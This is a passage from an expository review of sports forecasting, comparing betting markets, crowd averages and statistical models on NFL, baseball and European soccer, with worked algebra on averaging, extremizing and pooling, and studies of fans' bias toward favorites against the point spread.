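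Noise probably explains most of why the crowds appear less well calibrated than the bookmakers in the table, and the paid respondents much worse. If the forecasts fill ten bins, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated forecaster a calibration error of about 0.02 over 7,000 games, 0.03 over 2,000 games and 0.10 over the 220 or so games in the Mechanical Turk poll. The Las Vegas probabilities also had an advantage, because Goel and colleagues had used past results to fit the conversion from point spreads to probabilities. The two polls had no games in common, so a difference of 0.01 between any two rows of the table means little.

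Goel and colleagues also tested how well each source predicted the final margin. The markets missed by 13.3 points (root mean squared error), the ProbabilitySports crowd average by 13.4, the win-loss model by 13.7 and the baseline by 14.5. The researchers correctly describe the win-loss model as only 3% worse than the market, but most of the 13.3 points is luck that no forecaster can remove. The market improved on the baseline by 1.2 points, the crowd average by 1.1 and the win-loss model by 0.8. The win-loss model therefore achieved two-thirds of the market's improvement, and the crowd average achieved over 90%.

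Most NFL games are between fairly even teams, which could hide the weaknesses of a crude forecast. Goel and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 37% of games in their data between a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 games and one that had lost at least 9. The baseline's error rose to 15.1 points, but the others hardly changed: 13.0 for TradeSports, 13.2 for Las Vegas, 13.4 for ProbabilitySports and 13.5 for the win-loss model.

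Baseball was another test, because its fans collect far more statistics and a market might make better use of them. Over 19,633 major league games, the Las Vegas market and the win-loss model both had a root mean squared error of 0.49, against 0.50 for a baseline that gave the home team a 54% chance in every game. The market's discrimination was 0.09 and the model's 0.07. Forecasting 50% for every game also gives an error of 0.50, so even the market's forecasts were little help in predicting who would win a given game.

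### Objections to the comparison

Sport may be a special case because leagues try to keep games uncertain, so Goel and colleagues looked at forecasts of the opening-weekend revenue of 97 films as well. A play-money market had an error of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, a model using the number of screens and web searches had 0.69, and a constant forecast had 1.90. They also cited election studies in which corrected polls and a simple statistical model beat the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money market on politics.

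Small differences can also be worth a lot of money to a bettor who makes thousands of bets. Goel and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that a gap of a few percent would change many decisions in business or government, where the forecast is only one of several sources of error. Another objection is that markets react faster than polls or models. When Colin Powell called a press conference in 1995, the price of a contract on his winning the Republican nomination collapsed within minutes, before he had said anything. Goel and colleagues reply that few decisions need an answer that quickly, and that someone could rerun a poll or a model almost as fast.

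More seriously, the polls were not independent of the markets. As in the Monash contest, entrants could look up the betting odds before they tipped, and the contest's tips were also public. The crowd average may therefore have been close to the market partly because entrants copied the odds. The win-loss model used only past results, so it is cleaner evidence that simple methods do nearly as well.

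The closest repeat of the comparison on recent games is a personal project, *Sportsbook Pricing vs. Prediction Markets*, which covers all 285 games of the 2025 NFL season. The average of seven bookmakers' probabilities had a two-way Brier score of 0.2101, better than any of the seven individually. The broadcaster ESPN's published probabilities scored 0.2216, and Polymarket, a prediction market where people traded $1.14 billion on those games, scored 0.2224. The 0.012 gap between Polymarket and the bookmaker average is larger than any gap in 2003, but the project may have compared late bookmaker odds with earlier Polymarket prices, which could explain some of it.

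### Why averaging helps

The crowd average did well although most of the people in it did badly, and the reason is a short piece of algebra. Let *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ be the probabilities that *n* people give to the home team, let *p̄* be their average, and let *y* be 1 if the home team wins and 0 if it does not. Each person's error can be split in two:

*p*ᵢ − *y* = (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*) + (*p̄* − *y*).

Square both sides and average over all the people. The cross term is 2(*p̄* − *y*) times the average of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*), which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives

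(*p̄* − *y*)² = average of (*p*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the forecasts. Suppose three people give the home team 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and it wins. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.117. Their forecasts average 0.7, and the spread around that is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3 = 0.027. The crowd's squared error is 0.117 − 0.027 = 0.090, which matches (1 − 0.7)². If the home team loses, the individual squared errors average 0.517, the spread is still 0.027, and the crowd's squared error is 0.490.

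The crowd average therefore never has a worse Brier score than its average member, whatever the result, and it has a better one whenever people disagree. It may not beat its best member, though. The person who said 0.9 had a squared error of only 0.01 when the home team won. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the number of winners picked correctly.

Averaging helped unusually much in ProbabilityFootball because the tips were so scattered. In 2004 the average entrant finished on −944 points, while the crowd average scored 3,371. Reeves and Pennock found in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* that only 6 of that year's 2,231 players beat the crowd average. Dani and colleagues also averaged the tips of only those entrants who finished below zero. In 2004 this average scored 2,717, which would have ranked 62nd, and in the other four seasons it would have ranked between 23rd and 78th. These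 players' extreme tips pointed in different directions often enough to cancel out.

The same algebra shows that the average of *n* people picked at random has an expected squared error that exceeds the whole crowd's by about the spread divided by *n*. Averaging five people removes four-fifths of the gap between a single person and the crowd, and averaging ten removes nine-tenths. Reeves and Pennock's results fit this pattern. A single random player had a badly negative score, a random pair had a less negative but still bad one, and groups of three or more scored above zero. Only 16% of players beat the average group of five, and only 5% beat the average group of ten. Reeves and Pennock conclude that someone who can see nine other people's tips should ignore them only if that person believes he or she is among the best 5% of players.

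More disagreement does not by itself make a crowd's average more accurate. If every entrant added a random number to each tip, the spread would grow, but the average individual error would grow just as much, and the average of a large crowd would hardly move. Averaging helps when people's errors are weakly related, but it cannot remove an error that the whole crowd shares. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) distinguishes weakly related errors from a spread of estimates.

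### Underconfident averages and extremizing

Averaging probabilities tends to give forecasts that are too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) traces this to two causes.

Probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, so errors near either end have more room toward the middle. Suppose a team's true chance is 90%, and people misjudge it equally in both directions when measured in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Half of them say 96% and half say 77%. The average of their forecasts is 86%, but averaging the log odds and converting back gives 90%.

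People also know different things, and each is rightly cautious about how little they know. Suppose two teams look even, and two people each have a different clue that alone would justify a forecast of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the clues are independent, the odds multiply to 49 to 9, so someone with both clues would forecast 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove more generally, in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, that a weighted average of different forecasts does not behave like a forecast based on all the forecasters' information, so it needs a correction.

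Extremizing makes that correction, commonly by raising the odds of the combined forecast to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, the average of 70% becomes 84%, which is exactly right for two independent clues. But if both people had read the same injury report, 70% would already be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse. The forecasts alone don't show which situation applies, so the power has to be estimated from past data. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives this as a reason for skepticism, since a power that fits one set of questions may not suit the next.

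*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that extremizing should move a forecast away from the base rate, not away from 50%. In the NFL, the base rate for home teams is about 58%. If a crowd gives the home team 55%, it thinks this team is less likely to win than the average home team, so the forecast should go down, whereas extremizing away from 50% would push it up. The paper's Bayesian methods made the average *less* extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data.

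The published errors allow a rough check on whether the ProbabilityFootball crowd average needed extremizing. The error on each game is the probability given to the losing team. If a forecaster correctly gives the favorite a probability *f*, that error is 1 − *f* when the favorite wins and *f* when it loses. The expected absolute error is then 2*f*(1 − *f*), and the expected squared error is *f*(1 − *f*), half as much. A well-calibrated forecaster's absolute error over a season should therefore be about twice the squared error. A higher ratio suggests too much caution, and a lower one suggests overconfidence. For the crowd average over Chen and colleagues' 210 games, the errors were 0.429 and 0.217, a ratio of 1.97. Luck can easily move the ratio by 0.05 over that many games, so there is no sign that the crowd was too cautious.

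That makes sense for NFL games, because most of what fans know about them is public, so few entrants had clues that the others lacked. Many entrants were also wildly overconfident, which would offset the pull of averaging towards 50%. Market prices on basketball show a similar pattern. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) fitted a curve to correct Polymarket's pre-game prices, using NBA games from earlier seasons. When it applied the curve to the 2026 season, the corrected prices scored no better than the raw ones.

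### Weighted and logarithmic pools

A simple average is a linear pool with equal weights. A logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each team and rescales the results to sum to 1, which is the same as averaging the log odds. For the forecasts of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, it gives 0.73 instead of 0.70. The difference is larger when somebody is nearly certain. If one person says 99% and two say 50%, the average is 66%, but the logarithmic pool gives 82%. If anybody says 100%, the logarithmic pool also gives 100%, so Chen and colleagues changed tips of 100% to 99% and tips of 0% to 1%.

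| Forecast, 210 games in 2003 | Absolute error | Squared error | Ratio | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsFutures | 0.425 | 0.211 | 2.01 | 15.4 |
| TradeSports | 0.428 | 0.212 | 2.02 | 15.3 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.429 | 0.217 | 1.97 | 13.1 |
| Logarithmic pool, best 200 entrants so far | 0.427 | 0.219 | 1.95 | 12.4 |
| Logarithmic pool, weights from past scores | 0.406 | 0.224 | 1.81 | 10.4 |
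| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.402 | 0.225 | 1.79 | 10.0 |

The logarithmic pool of everyone has the lowest absolute error and the highest squared error. Squared error is more trustworthy here because absolute error rewards extreme forecasts. The pool's ratio of 1.79 is well below 2, which luck is unlikely to explain, so the pool was overconfident. Chen and colleagues found that lower-ranked entrants entered 0% and 100% most often. Adding more of them improved the logarithmic pool at first but hurt it beyond about 500 members, whereas the simple average improved up to about 200 people and then levelled off. A logarithmic pool would suit cautious, well-informed forecasters, but many people who enter an open contest are neither cautious nor well informed.

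Weighting people by their past scores made no noticeable difference to the simple average. Dani and colleagues tested a range of machine-learning methods over five seasons, and most failed to beat that average. The best, which they call the Variance algorithm, uses only the forecasts, not the game results. It starts with the simple average, measures how far each person's forecasts usually are from it, gives less weight to people who are usually far away, and repeats with the new average until the weights settle.

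| Season | Entrants | Simple average | Variance algorithm | Average of best 30 so far | Top entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 625 | 2,561 | 2,979 | 2,864 | 3,185 |
| 2001 | 786 | 2,574 | 2,660 | 2,589 | 3,445 |
| 2002 | 1,257 | 2,562 | 2,627 | 2,529 | 3,339 |
| 2003 | 1,969 | 3,298 | 3,498 | 3,731 | 4,218 |
| 2004 | 2,231 | 3,371 | 3,456 | 2,986 | 3,747 |

The Variance algorithm beat the simple average in all five seasons, but by only about 0.65 points a game, or 0.0016 on the Brier scale. In the two seasons for which Dani and colleagues tested the difference, it was significant only at the 10% level. Averaging the 30 best entrants so far gained 433 points in 2003 and lost 385 in 2004. Nobody knows at the start of a season who the top entrant will be, but that entrant finished ahead of every method in every season except 2000, when a version of the Variance algorithm limited to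 20 people scored two points higher.

Dani and colleagues also simulated a market in which entrants bet on their own tips, so that successful entrants grew richer and gained influence over the price. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had proposed this as an advantage of play money. The simulated market beat the simple average in 2000 and 2003 and lost to it in the other three seasons. Real markets may work better because traders can react to one another and to late news. *Crowds Believe in You* cites a large forecasting tournament in which market prices were more accurate than the simple average of forecasters' probabilities.

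Pooling forecasts has also helped when the forecasters are language models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared pairs of weaker models, combined using weights learned from past questions, with single models with recalibrated probabilities. In most of 16 comparisons, the best pair had a lower Brier score than the recalibrated single model.

### The "surprisingly popular" method

Every method so far gives the most weight to the majority view, or to people close to it. If a minority is better informed, averaging lets the majority outweigh it. The "surprisingly popular" method is meant to find such minorities. It asks people who will win and what share of the others will agree, then picks the team that more people chose than the group expected. The idea is that people with unusual knowledge often know that it is unusual, so they predict that few will agree with them.

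Lee, Danileiko and Vi, in *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"*, give corrected results for the 256 regular-season games of 2017. Each week they paid 100 people on Mechanical Turk for their picks and used only those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, an average of 18 a week. For one game, the group expected 20% to pick the Cleveland Browns over the Pittsburgh Steelers, and 22% did. This made the Browns surprisingly popular, but the Steelers won. In another game, the group expected 46% to pick the Minnesota Vikings over the New Orleans Saints, and 50% did. This made the Vikings surprisingly popular, and they won.

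The 2018 paper reported that the surprisingly popular method made 174 correct picks, slightly more than a plain majority vote. Correcting a coding error lowers that to 170. The majority vote of the same people got 172.5, counting a tie as half, and so did the majority vote of 94 media experts. Of those experts, 19 individually did better than the method, six did as well and 69 did worse.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, repeated the test on 216 games of the 2018 season, using a preregistered analysis plan. Their forecasters were psychology students, whose majority vote was right in 53.9% of games, below the 58% that home teams win in the long run. The surprisingly popular method was right in 51.4%. Among the fifth of the students who scored best on a quiz about the NFL, the surprisingly popular method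 got 130 games right and the majority vote got 127.5.

The method did better on basketball, where the forecasters were mostly members of online forums about the NBA and sports betting. Over 465 games it was right 313 times, compared with 306.5 for the majority vote and 317 for the statistical model of the website FiveThirtyEight. Its lead of 6.5 games over the majority vote could easily be luck. The three results give little reason to use the method for sport, where a minority rarely knows something that the majority could not also have read.

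Another weakness of vote counts, which probabilities avoid, is that the share of people who pick a team is not the team's chance of winning. If 94 experts all think a team has a 70% chance, all 94 will pick it. Lee and colleagues' media experts were often nearly unanimous about an NFL game, yet the fitted accuracy of even a unanimous vote was only about 80%. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, studied 39 datasets in which people labeled items and found that the majority's share usually understated how likely the majority was to be right.

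## Picking against the point spread: when the crowd is wrong

The crowd average did well in ProbabilityFootball because many entrants' errors canceled out. When fans bet against a point spread, most lean towards the favorite, so their errors add up instead.

### An easy question and a hard one

Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest* describes an NFL game in which the New England Patriots were 6.5-point favorites over the Pittsburgh Steelers. A bet on the Patriots won only if they won by seven or more, which bettors call covering the spread. A bet on the Steelers won if they won the game or lost by six or fewer. If the spread is accurate, each bet has about a 50% chance, so knowing that the Patriots are the better team doesn't help. The bettor has to judge whether they are better by more than the bookmaker thinks. Bettors usually risk $110 to win $100, so they must be right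 52.4% of the time to break even.

Psychologists think many people answer the easier question, "who will win?", and then fail to adjust enough for the spread. Simmons and Nelson (2006) argue in *Intuitive Confidence* that the favorite comes to mind so easily that people feel sure of it. In one test, participants picked against spreads they had set themselves. Those who were confident about the winner still tended to pick the favorite, while those who were unsure showed no consistent preference. Someone who expects a team to win by 7 has no reason to prefer that team at a spread of 7, so ignorance about the teams cannot explain the confident participants' preference for the favorite.

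Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*, found the same preference for favorites in basketball. They recruited 330 people online, taught them how spreads work and kept the 248 who then answered two test questions correctly. Each participant saw 11 NBA games between unnamed teams and was given only the teams' win-loss records and average points scored and allowed. Participants picked the favorite against the spread 64.4% of the time, and the majority picked it in 34 of the 44 games in the study. Participants picked the favorite more often in games where people had named the likely winner quickly. That fits the idea of a fast first answer, but the study did not manipulate speed, so it cannot show that speed caused the choice.

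### The season-long experiment

*Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) tested whether a crowd of committed NFL fans would make this mistake, and whether it would learn. The fans came from different parts of the United States and bet more than $20,000 over a season. The researchers raised the spreads so that favorites had to win by more than an accurate spread would require. A crowd that judged margins well would have bet on the underdogs.

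The fans picked favorites more often than underdogs, even when they knew the spreads were unfair to favorites. This tendency grew during the season. Simmons and colleagues think the fans may have taken credit for their wins and explained away their losses, so they trusted their first impressions more after wins and learned little from losses.

When the fans estimated the margin of victory instead of choosing a side, the bias disappeared and their predictions were more accurate. Suppose three fans expect a favorite to win by 4, 6 and 8 points, and the spread is 7.5. Their average estimate is 6, which is below the spread and so points to the underdog. If asked to choose a side, all three might still pick the favorite because they expect it to win.

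Majority voting amplifies a bias that fans share. If 101 fans each independently back the favorite 60% of the time, regardless of the matchup, the majority will back it in about 98% of games. If favorites cover the spread in only 48% of games, the majority will be right about 48% of the time, and adding a thousand more fans would not help.

Simmons (2012), in *Elephants Weigh More Than…Elephants*, extends the argument to other judgments of whether a number, such as a shop's price or a company's share price, is too high or too low.

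### Levitt's contest data

Bookmakers rarely show researchers how much people bet on each side, so economist Steven Levitt's *How Do Markets Function?* (2002) uses picks from a contest that an online bookmaker ran during the 2001–02 NFL season. Each of the 285 entrants paid $250 and picked five games a week against the spread for 17 weeks. All the entry fees went to prizes, with 60% going to the entrant with the most correct picks. The data include 19,770 picks on 242 games, about 80 a game.

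| Team picked | Share of picks in such games | Picks that won, 2001–02 | Games in which such teams covered, 21 seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home favorite | 56.1% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| Visiting underdog | 43.9% | 50.4% | 51.2% |
| Visiting favorite | 68.2% | 47.8% | 46.7% |
| Home underdog | 31.8% | 57.7% | 53.3% |
| All favorites | 60.6% | 48.5% | 48.2% |
| All underdogs | 39.4% | 52.6% | 51.8% |

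The less popular a kind of team was, the more often picks on it won. One season of about 240 games proves little about win rates, since chance can move them by three percentage points or more. The last column is better evidence because it covers 4,793 games, and a shortfall of 1.8 percentage points over that many games is unlikely to be luck.

Three-quarters of the entrants picked favorites more often than underdogs. Unlike the fans in the experiment, entrants moved away from favorites during the season, from 63.4% of picks in the first half to 56.3% in the second. Levitt was unsure whether this shift was peculiar to that year. Entrants could hardly have learned to make it from their own results, because over 85 picks the difference between winning 48% and 50% is less than two games, and luck typically moves the total by four or five.

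Levitt also found no sign that some entrants were better than others. Their win totals looked like coin-toss results, and a good record up to a given week did not predict a good record afterwards. Pooling their opinions helped little, if at all. The quarter of picks least popular for their type won 46.6% of the time. The most popular quarter won 50.4%, less than the quarter just below it, and the overall relationship between popularity and winning was not statistically significant.

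### How a bookmaker can profit from the lean

In almost half the games in Levitt's data, at least two-thirds of the picks were on one side. Which team was the favorite and whether it was at home helped to predict which side. These results do not fit what many writers on betting had assumed, that bookmakers set the spread to attract equal money on both sides, so that the losers pay the winners and the bookmaker keeps the commission.

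Levitt argues that a bookmaker can do better by leaving the bets unbalanced. Let *f* be the share of money on the favorite, *p* the chance that the favorite covers, and *v* the commission on losing bets, normally 0.10. The share of money that loses is

*L* = *f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *f*)*p*,

and the bookmaker's expected profit per dollar bet is

(1 + *v*)*L* − (1 − *L*) = (2 + *v*)*L* − 1.

If either *f* or *p* is one half, *L* is also one half, and the profit is *v*/2, or 5%. If 63% of the money is on favorites that cover only 48% of the time, *L* rises to 0.505 and the profit to 6.1%. The bookmaker gets this extra profit by setting the spread slightly too high. If the spread were much higher, people could profit by betting on every underdog. They would need to win 52.4% of their bets to break even, slightly more than the 51.8% in the table.

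Levitt estimated that the entrants should have won 49.45% of their picks, which would raise a bookmaker's gross profit by 23% over a balanced book. They won 50.1%, and at that rate the bookmaker would have made 4.8%, slightly less than from balanced bets. Levitt treats this better-than-expected result as weak evidence that the entrants' opinions contained some information. The 23% is therefore a forecast of what the bias should be worth to a bookmaker over many seasons, and these entrants' picks would not have produced that gain.

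Paul and Weinbach, in *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?*, object that contest entrants pay a fixed $250 fee, so no single pick costs them anything, and that the fee is trivial to people who bet more than that every week. They collected the share of dollars bet on each side of 256 NFL games at one online bookmaker in 2006–07. In their fitted model, a home favorite of 3 points draws about 56% of the money and a visiting favorite of 3 points draws more than 72%. Since a team has to be good to be favored away from home, they suggest that bettors overrate good teams. When at least 70% of the money was on the favorite, the underdog covered in 66 of 103 games.

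That was an unusually bad season for favorites. *Prices, Point Spreads and Profits* (Humphreys, 2010) gives averages from four online bookmakers for 2005 to 2008, including the season that Paul and Weinbach studied.

| Season | Bets on favorites | Favorites that covered | Simulated bookmaker profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 61.6% | 55% | 3.7% |
| 2006 | 60.3% | 42% | 7.7% |
| 2007 | 62.3% | 51% | 5.0% |
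| 2008 | 61.5% | 49% | 5.5% |

The share of bets on favorites hardly changed, while the favorites' results varied widely. The simulated profits, assuming equal stakes on every game at the closing spread, average 5.5%, slightly above the 5% from a balanced book. Standard tests also showed that the spreads were mostly unbiased predictors of the final margin. So bettors lean towards favorites very consistently, but this costs them little, and the loss is hard to distinguish from chance over a few seasons. Betting on home underdogs looked like a winning strategy in Levitt's data, but Paul and Weinbach note that it would have lost heavily in 2005–06.

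Bettors sometimes beat the bookmakers. Fortune (2025) reported that so many favorites won late in the 2024 NFL season that Nevada's bookmakers lost more than $2 million on football in December, their first monthly loss on the sport since 2012.

The effect of spread size on bettors' lean toward favorites varies across studies. The share of money on favorites rose with the spread in Paul and Weinbach's data, while Levitt found almost no relationship. In Simmons and Nelson's experiments, people picked favorites less often as the spread grew. Shank (2019), in *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, found that bettors were less keen on favorites when the spread was small or large. A large spread is a strong reason to doubt the favorite, but the winner of such a game usually seems obvious, which draws bettors to the favorite. The balance between these two effects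 may differ across samples. Greenberg and Purdum (2025), in *Betting recap*, describe the public as usually backing favorites, but they reported that 75% of the bets at one bookmaker were on the Cincinnati Bengals when the Green Bay Packers were favored by 14.5 points in October 2025.

### An office contest

Joseph Simmons, who ran the season-long experiment with his colleagues, later represented his department in an NFL contest at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. He described the contest on Data Colada, the blog he writes with Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn. The entrants made 239 picks against the spread over 16 weeks. All of his opponents picked significantly more favorites than underdogs. Simmons ignored his own impressions, followed a statistical model by Cade Massey and Rufus Peabody for every pick, and won.

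The win is weaker evidence about the bias than it looks. Simmons describes the Las Vegas spreads as accurate, and if they are, preferring favorites doesn't lower the expected number of correct picks. His advantage probably came from the model's information about particular games, with some help from luck. Over 239 coin-flip picks, chance typically shifts the number of correct picks by about eight.

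### The crowd, the spreads or the question?

The spreads account for much of the crowd's poor record in the 2011 experiment. If they had been accurate, fans who always took the favorite would have been right about half the time. Because the spreads were set against favorites, a crowd that preferred favorites was bound to do badly, and one with an irrational preference for underdogs would have looked wise. In Walker and colleagues' sample, favorites happened to cover the spread in 26 of 44 games, so the bias toward favorites would have helped. Still, the fans in the 2011 experiment knew that the spreads were unfair and did not adjust enough, which is a real failure of judgment.

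The lean toward favorites does not depend on unfair spreads. Walker and colleagues derived their spreads from the same statistics that participants saw, and favorites were still the popular choice. Their design also weakens Levitt's suggestion that people back favorites because it is more fun. People may well pay for enjoyment when they bet on real games, but these participants received a flat dollar to judge unnamed teams in games that were already over.

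That leaves the question fans were asked as the main cause, since fans in the 2011 experiment judged margins well when asked for them. If bettors lean heavily to one side and bookmakers let them, an accurate spread also depends a good deal on the bookmaker's skill. In that case, the Las Vegas forecasts that did so well against ProbabilityFootball were not simply an average of ordinary fans' opinions.

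Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) reanalyzed the experiment's data and found that the crowd was wise under every version of the question, although its members were biased and its predictions were not very accurate. They call a crowd wise if its expected error is smaller than an individual member's. The two papers differ mostly in how they define "wise." Beating the average member is a low bar, as the algebra for ProbabilityFootball showed, and someone deciding whether to follow the crowd's pick needs to know whether it is right more often than a coin flip.

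Asking for a number does not always remove a shared bias either. In *Goal-line oracles*, a crowd of fans estimated soccer teams' expected goals, a measure of the quality of their scoring chances. The crowd overestimated the six biggest clubs and underestimated the others. Because the fans overrated the same famous teams, averaging their estimates kept the error.

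## Soccer tipsters and score-prediction games in Europe

Most soccer tips name a result or a score and give no probability. About a quarter of matches end in a draw, so soccer tipsters must choose among three results and are right less often than people picking NFL winners. European researchers have scored tips from newspaper columnists, members of a betting website, players of an online game and customers of two pubs, usually against bookmakers' odds.

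### Newspaper tipsters

Forrest and Simmons (2000), in *Forecasting sport*, studied the tips that three newspapers printed for matches in England's four professional divisions. The tipsters did better than random picks but worse than always picking the home team. They also neglected public information, and only one seemed to know anything that the public did not. Combining the three tipsters' picks gave better forecasts than any one tipster's. The printed tips may not always have been the tipsters' best guesses, because a column that picked the home team in every match would be dull to read.

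*Modelling the Behaviour and Performance of Australian Football Tipsters*, by Amor and Griffiths, applied the same approach to five newspaper tipsters in Melbourne. Most passed simple tests of performance, but they too failed to make full use of public information.

Bookmakers are a harder standard. Forrest, Goddard and Simmons (2005), in *Odds-setters as forecasters*, found that the odds on English matches became more accurate over five years and that a statistical model could not beat them. Competition among bookmakers grew over the same period, which probably made inaccurate odds more expensive for them.

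### Tips against odds and prediction markets

Spann and Skiera (2009), in *Sports forecasting*, compared forecasts from the state-owned bookmaker, a play-money prediction market and newspaper tipsters on 678 to 837 games from three seasons of Germany's top division. The bookmaker and the market were equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the tipsters.

The tips were still useful when combined with the other forecasts. According to *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds* (Brown and Reade, 2018), the betting market in that study picked 53.7% of winners on its own and 56.5% when combined with the tips. Betting on the combined forecasts lost 9.1%, much less than a bettor with no insight would have lost given the bookmaker's 25% fee. Spann and Skiera calculated that selective betting would have been profitable with a fee of about 12%.

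Reade (2014), in *Information and Predictability*, made a similar comparison using 7,622 matches in England's top five divisions between 2011 and 2014. The odds came from 58 bookmakers and from betting exchanges, where bettors trade with one another. The tips came from members of Oddsportal, an odds-comparison website. Reade treated the most popular tip for each match as the tipsters' forecast.

| Division | Exchanges correct | Bookmakers correct | Tipsters correct |
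|---|---|---|---|
| Premier League | 55.9% | 55.3% | 52.7% |
| Championship | 45.4% | 45.3% | 43.5% |
| League One | 46.9% | 46.8% | 43.6% |
| League Two | 44.3% | 43.9% | 40.2% |
| Conference | 49.1% | 49.2% | 46.2% |

The tipsters trailed by two to four percentage points in every division. Home teams won 42.9% of all matches, so in the weaker divisions the tipsters did little or no better than always picking the home team. Reade expected forecasts to get worse further down the league system, where less news is available. The Conference, the lowest of the five divisions, was an exception, perhaps because it mixes professional and semi-professional clubs and so has more one-sided matches.

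Reade also treated the share of tipsters who picked a result as its probability, which makes the tipsters look very overconfident. On the fitted line, results that every tipster picked happened about 53% of the time, and results that nobody picked happened 23% of the time. For home wins, the tip shares had a two-way Brier score of 0.24 in the Premier League and about 0.30 or worse in the other divisions. A constant forecast of 43% would have scored about 0.245.

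Reade interprets this as evidence that ordinary bettors struggle to tell favorites from outsiders. Much of it results from treating vote shares as probabilities, the same problem that made NFL experts look unanimous. A draw is rarely the most likely result of a match, so tipsters seldom pick one, and the share of tips on draws was 9 to 13 percentage points below the share of matches drawn. The tip shares had smaller *absolute* errors than the odds, but absolute error rewards extreme forecasts.

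### Experts and lay people

Knowing more about soccer does not reliably produce better tips. Before the 2002 World Cup, Andersson, Edman and Ekman asked 251 people, from soccer experts to people who knew almost nothing about the sport, to forecast the first round. The experts did no better than the others and overestimated how well they had done. A simple rule that followed the official world rankings beat most participants.

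Brown and Reade also review studies with conflicting results. In Pachur and Biele's study, experts forecast better than lay people, partly because the lay people relied on which names they recognized. O'Leary found that a crowd of lay people forecast the 2014 World Cup better than five experts did. The crowd's size may explain its advantage, so the result need not mean that a typical lay person beat a typical expert.

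### The Oddsportal majority

Oddsportal offers no prizes but ranks its tipsters by the return that equal bets on their tips would have earned at average bookmaker odds. Under this ranking, a good tip is a result whose odds are too generous, even if it isn't the most likely result. Brown and Reade asked whether the tips contain information that the odds lack.

They collected the complete record of 4,995 randomly chosen members from 2012 to 2017, which came to 1.79 million tips on several sports. For each bet they looked only at the first listed result, such as a home win, so that their observations would be independent. They calculated the share of tipsters who had picked that result, and fitted the equation

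win = *a* + *b* × (1/odds) + *c* × (share of tipsters),

where "win" is 1 if the result happened and 0 if it did not. If the odds already reflected everything the tipsters knew, *c* would be zero. It was 0.019, so a result that every tipster picked happened about 1.9 percentage points more often than an equally priced result that none of them picked. In a second version, a result with a majority of tips behind it happened 1.6 points more often than one without.

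Those small differences were enough to turn a loss into a profit.

| Bets on the first listed result | Number of bets | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| All | 310,127 | −2.3% |
| Backed by the only tipster | 74,536 | −1.2% |
| Backed by a majority of two or more tipsters | 68,339 | +1.317% |
| Backed by a majority of the experienced tipsters | 74,013 | +0.8% |
| Backed by a majority of the skilled tipsters | 74,028 | +1.1% |

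The return on lone tips, derived from the paper's other figures, suggests that agreement between tipsters is more useful than one person's opinion, although events with a single tip may also be more obscure and carry larger margins. The crowds were tiny, with an average of about three tips per event from the sample, and more than half of the events had only one.

The profit is unlikely to be luck. The return on a single bet has a standard deviation of about 100 percentage points, so the average return on 68,339 bets has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and the tipsters' average return of 1.317% is more than three times that. Their preference for favorites doesn't explain the profit either, because favorites in this data were, if anything, slightly worse value than outsiders.

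Together, the tipsters had some information that the average odds left out, but very little. When Brown and Reade fitted their equation to the first half of the data and tested it on the second half, adding the tips reduced the squared error from 0.20506 to 0.20500. An improvement that small matters mainly to people who make thousands of bets.

The timing of the odds may explain part of the profit. Oddsportal records the average odds at the moment of the tip, not the closing odds, so the tipsters may only have reacted to news faster than the bookmakers. In Reade's earlier study, which used odds from just before kick-off, betting on the most popular tip lost 0.18% even at the best price any bookmaker offered, while betting on every result at the best prices gained 0.37%. The two studies cover different sports and samples, so the comparison is only suggestive. A bettor following the majority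 would also have to wait for it to form, and the odds might move in the meantime.

Brown and Reade credit the ranking for part of the tipsters' success. Someone who wants to top a table gains little by repeating what everyone knows, so contestants lean on their private information. This makes each forecast worse, but it gives private information more weight in the average. The prizes in ProbabilityFootball gave entrants a similar reason to take risks. But Oddsportal's tipsters can see earlier tips and may copy them, which would make their errors more alike. Brown and Reade think that hiding the tips until an event starts might make the majority tip more accurate.

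### Second thoughts in a score game

Superbru is an online game in which players forecast the exact score of each Premier League match. A correct score earns 3 points, a correct result with a nearly correct score earns 1.5, and any other correct result earns 1. Players can change a forecast until kick-off, and they see other players' forecasts only after locking in their own. The top prize is £50,000 for getting all ten scores right in a round.

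Singleton, Reade and Brown (2018), in *Going with your Gut*, studied 150 randomly chosen players who forecast all 380 matches of the 2017–18 season, or 57,000 forecasts. The players got the exact score right 9.2% of the time and the result right 49.6% of the time. The best player got 13.4% of scores right and the worst 5.5%.

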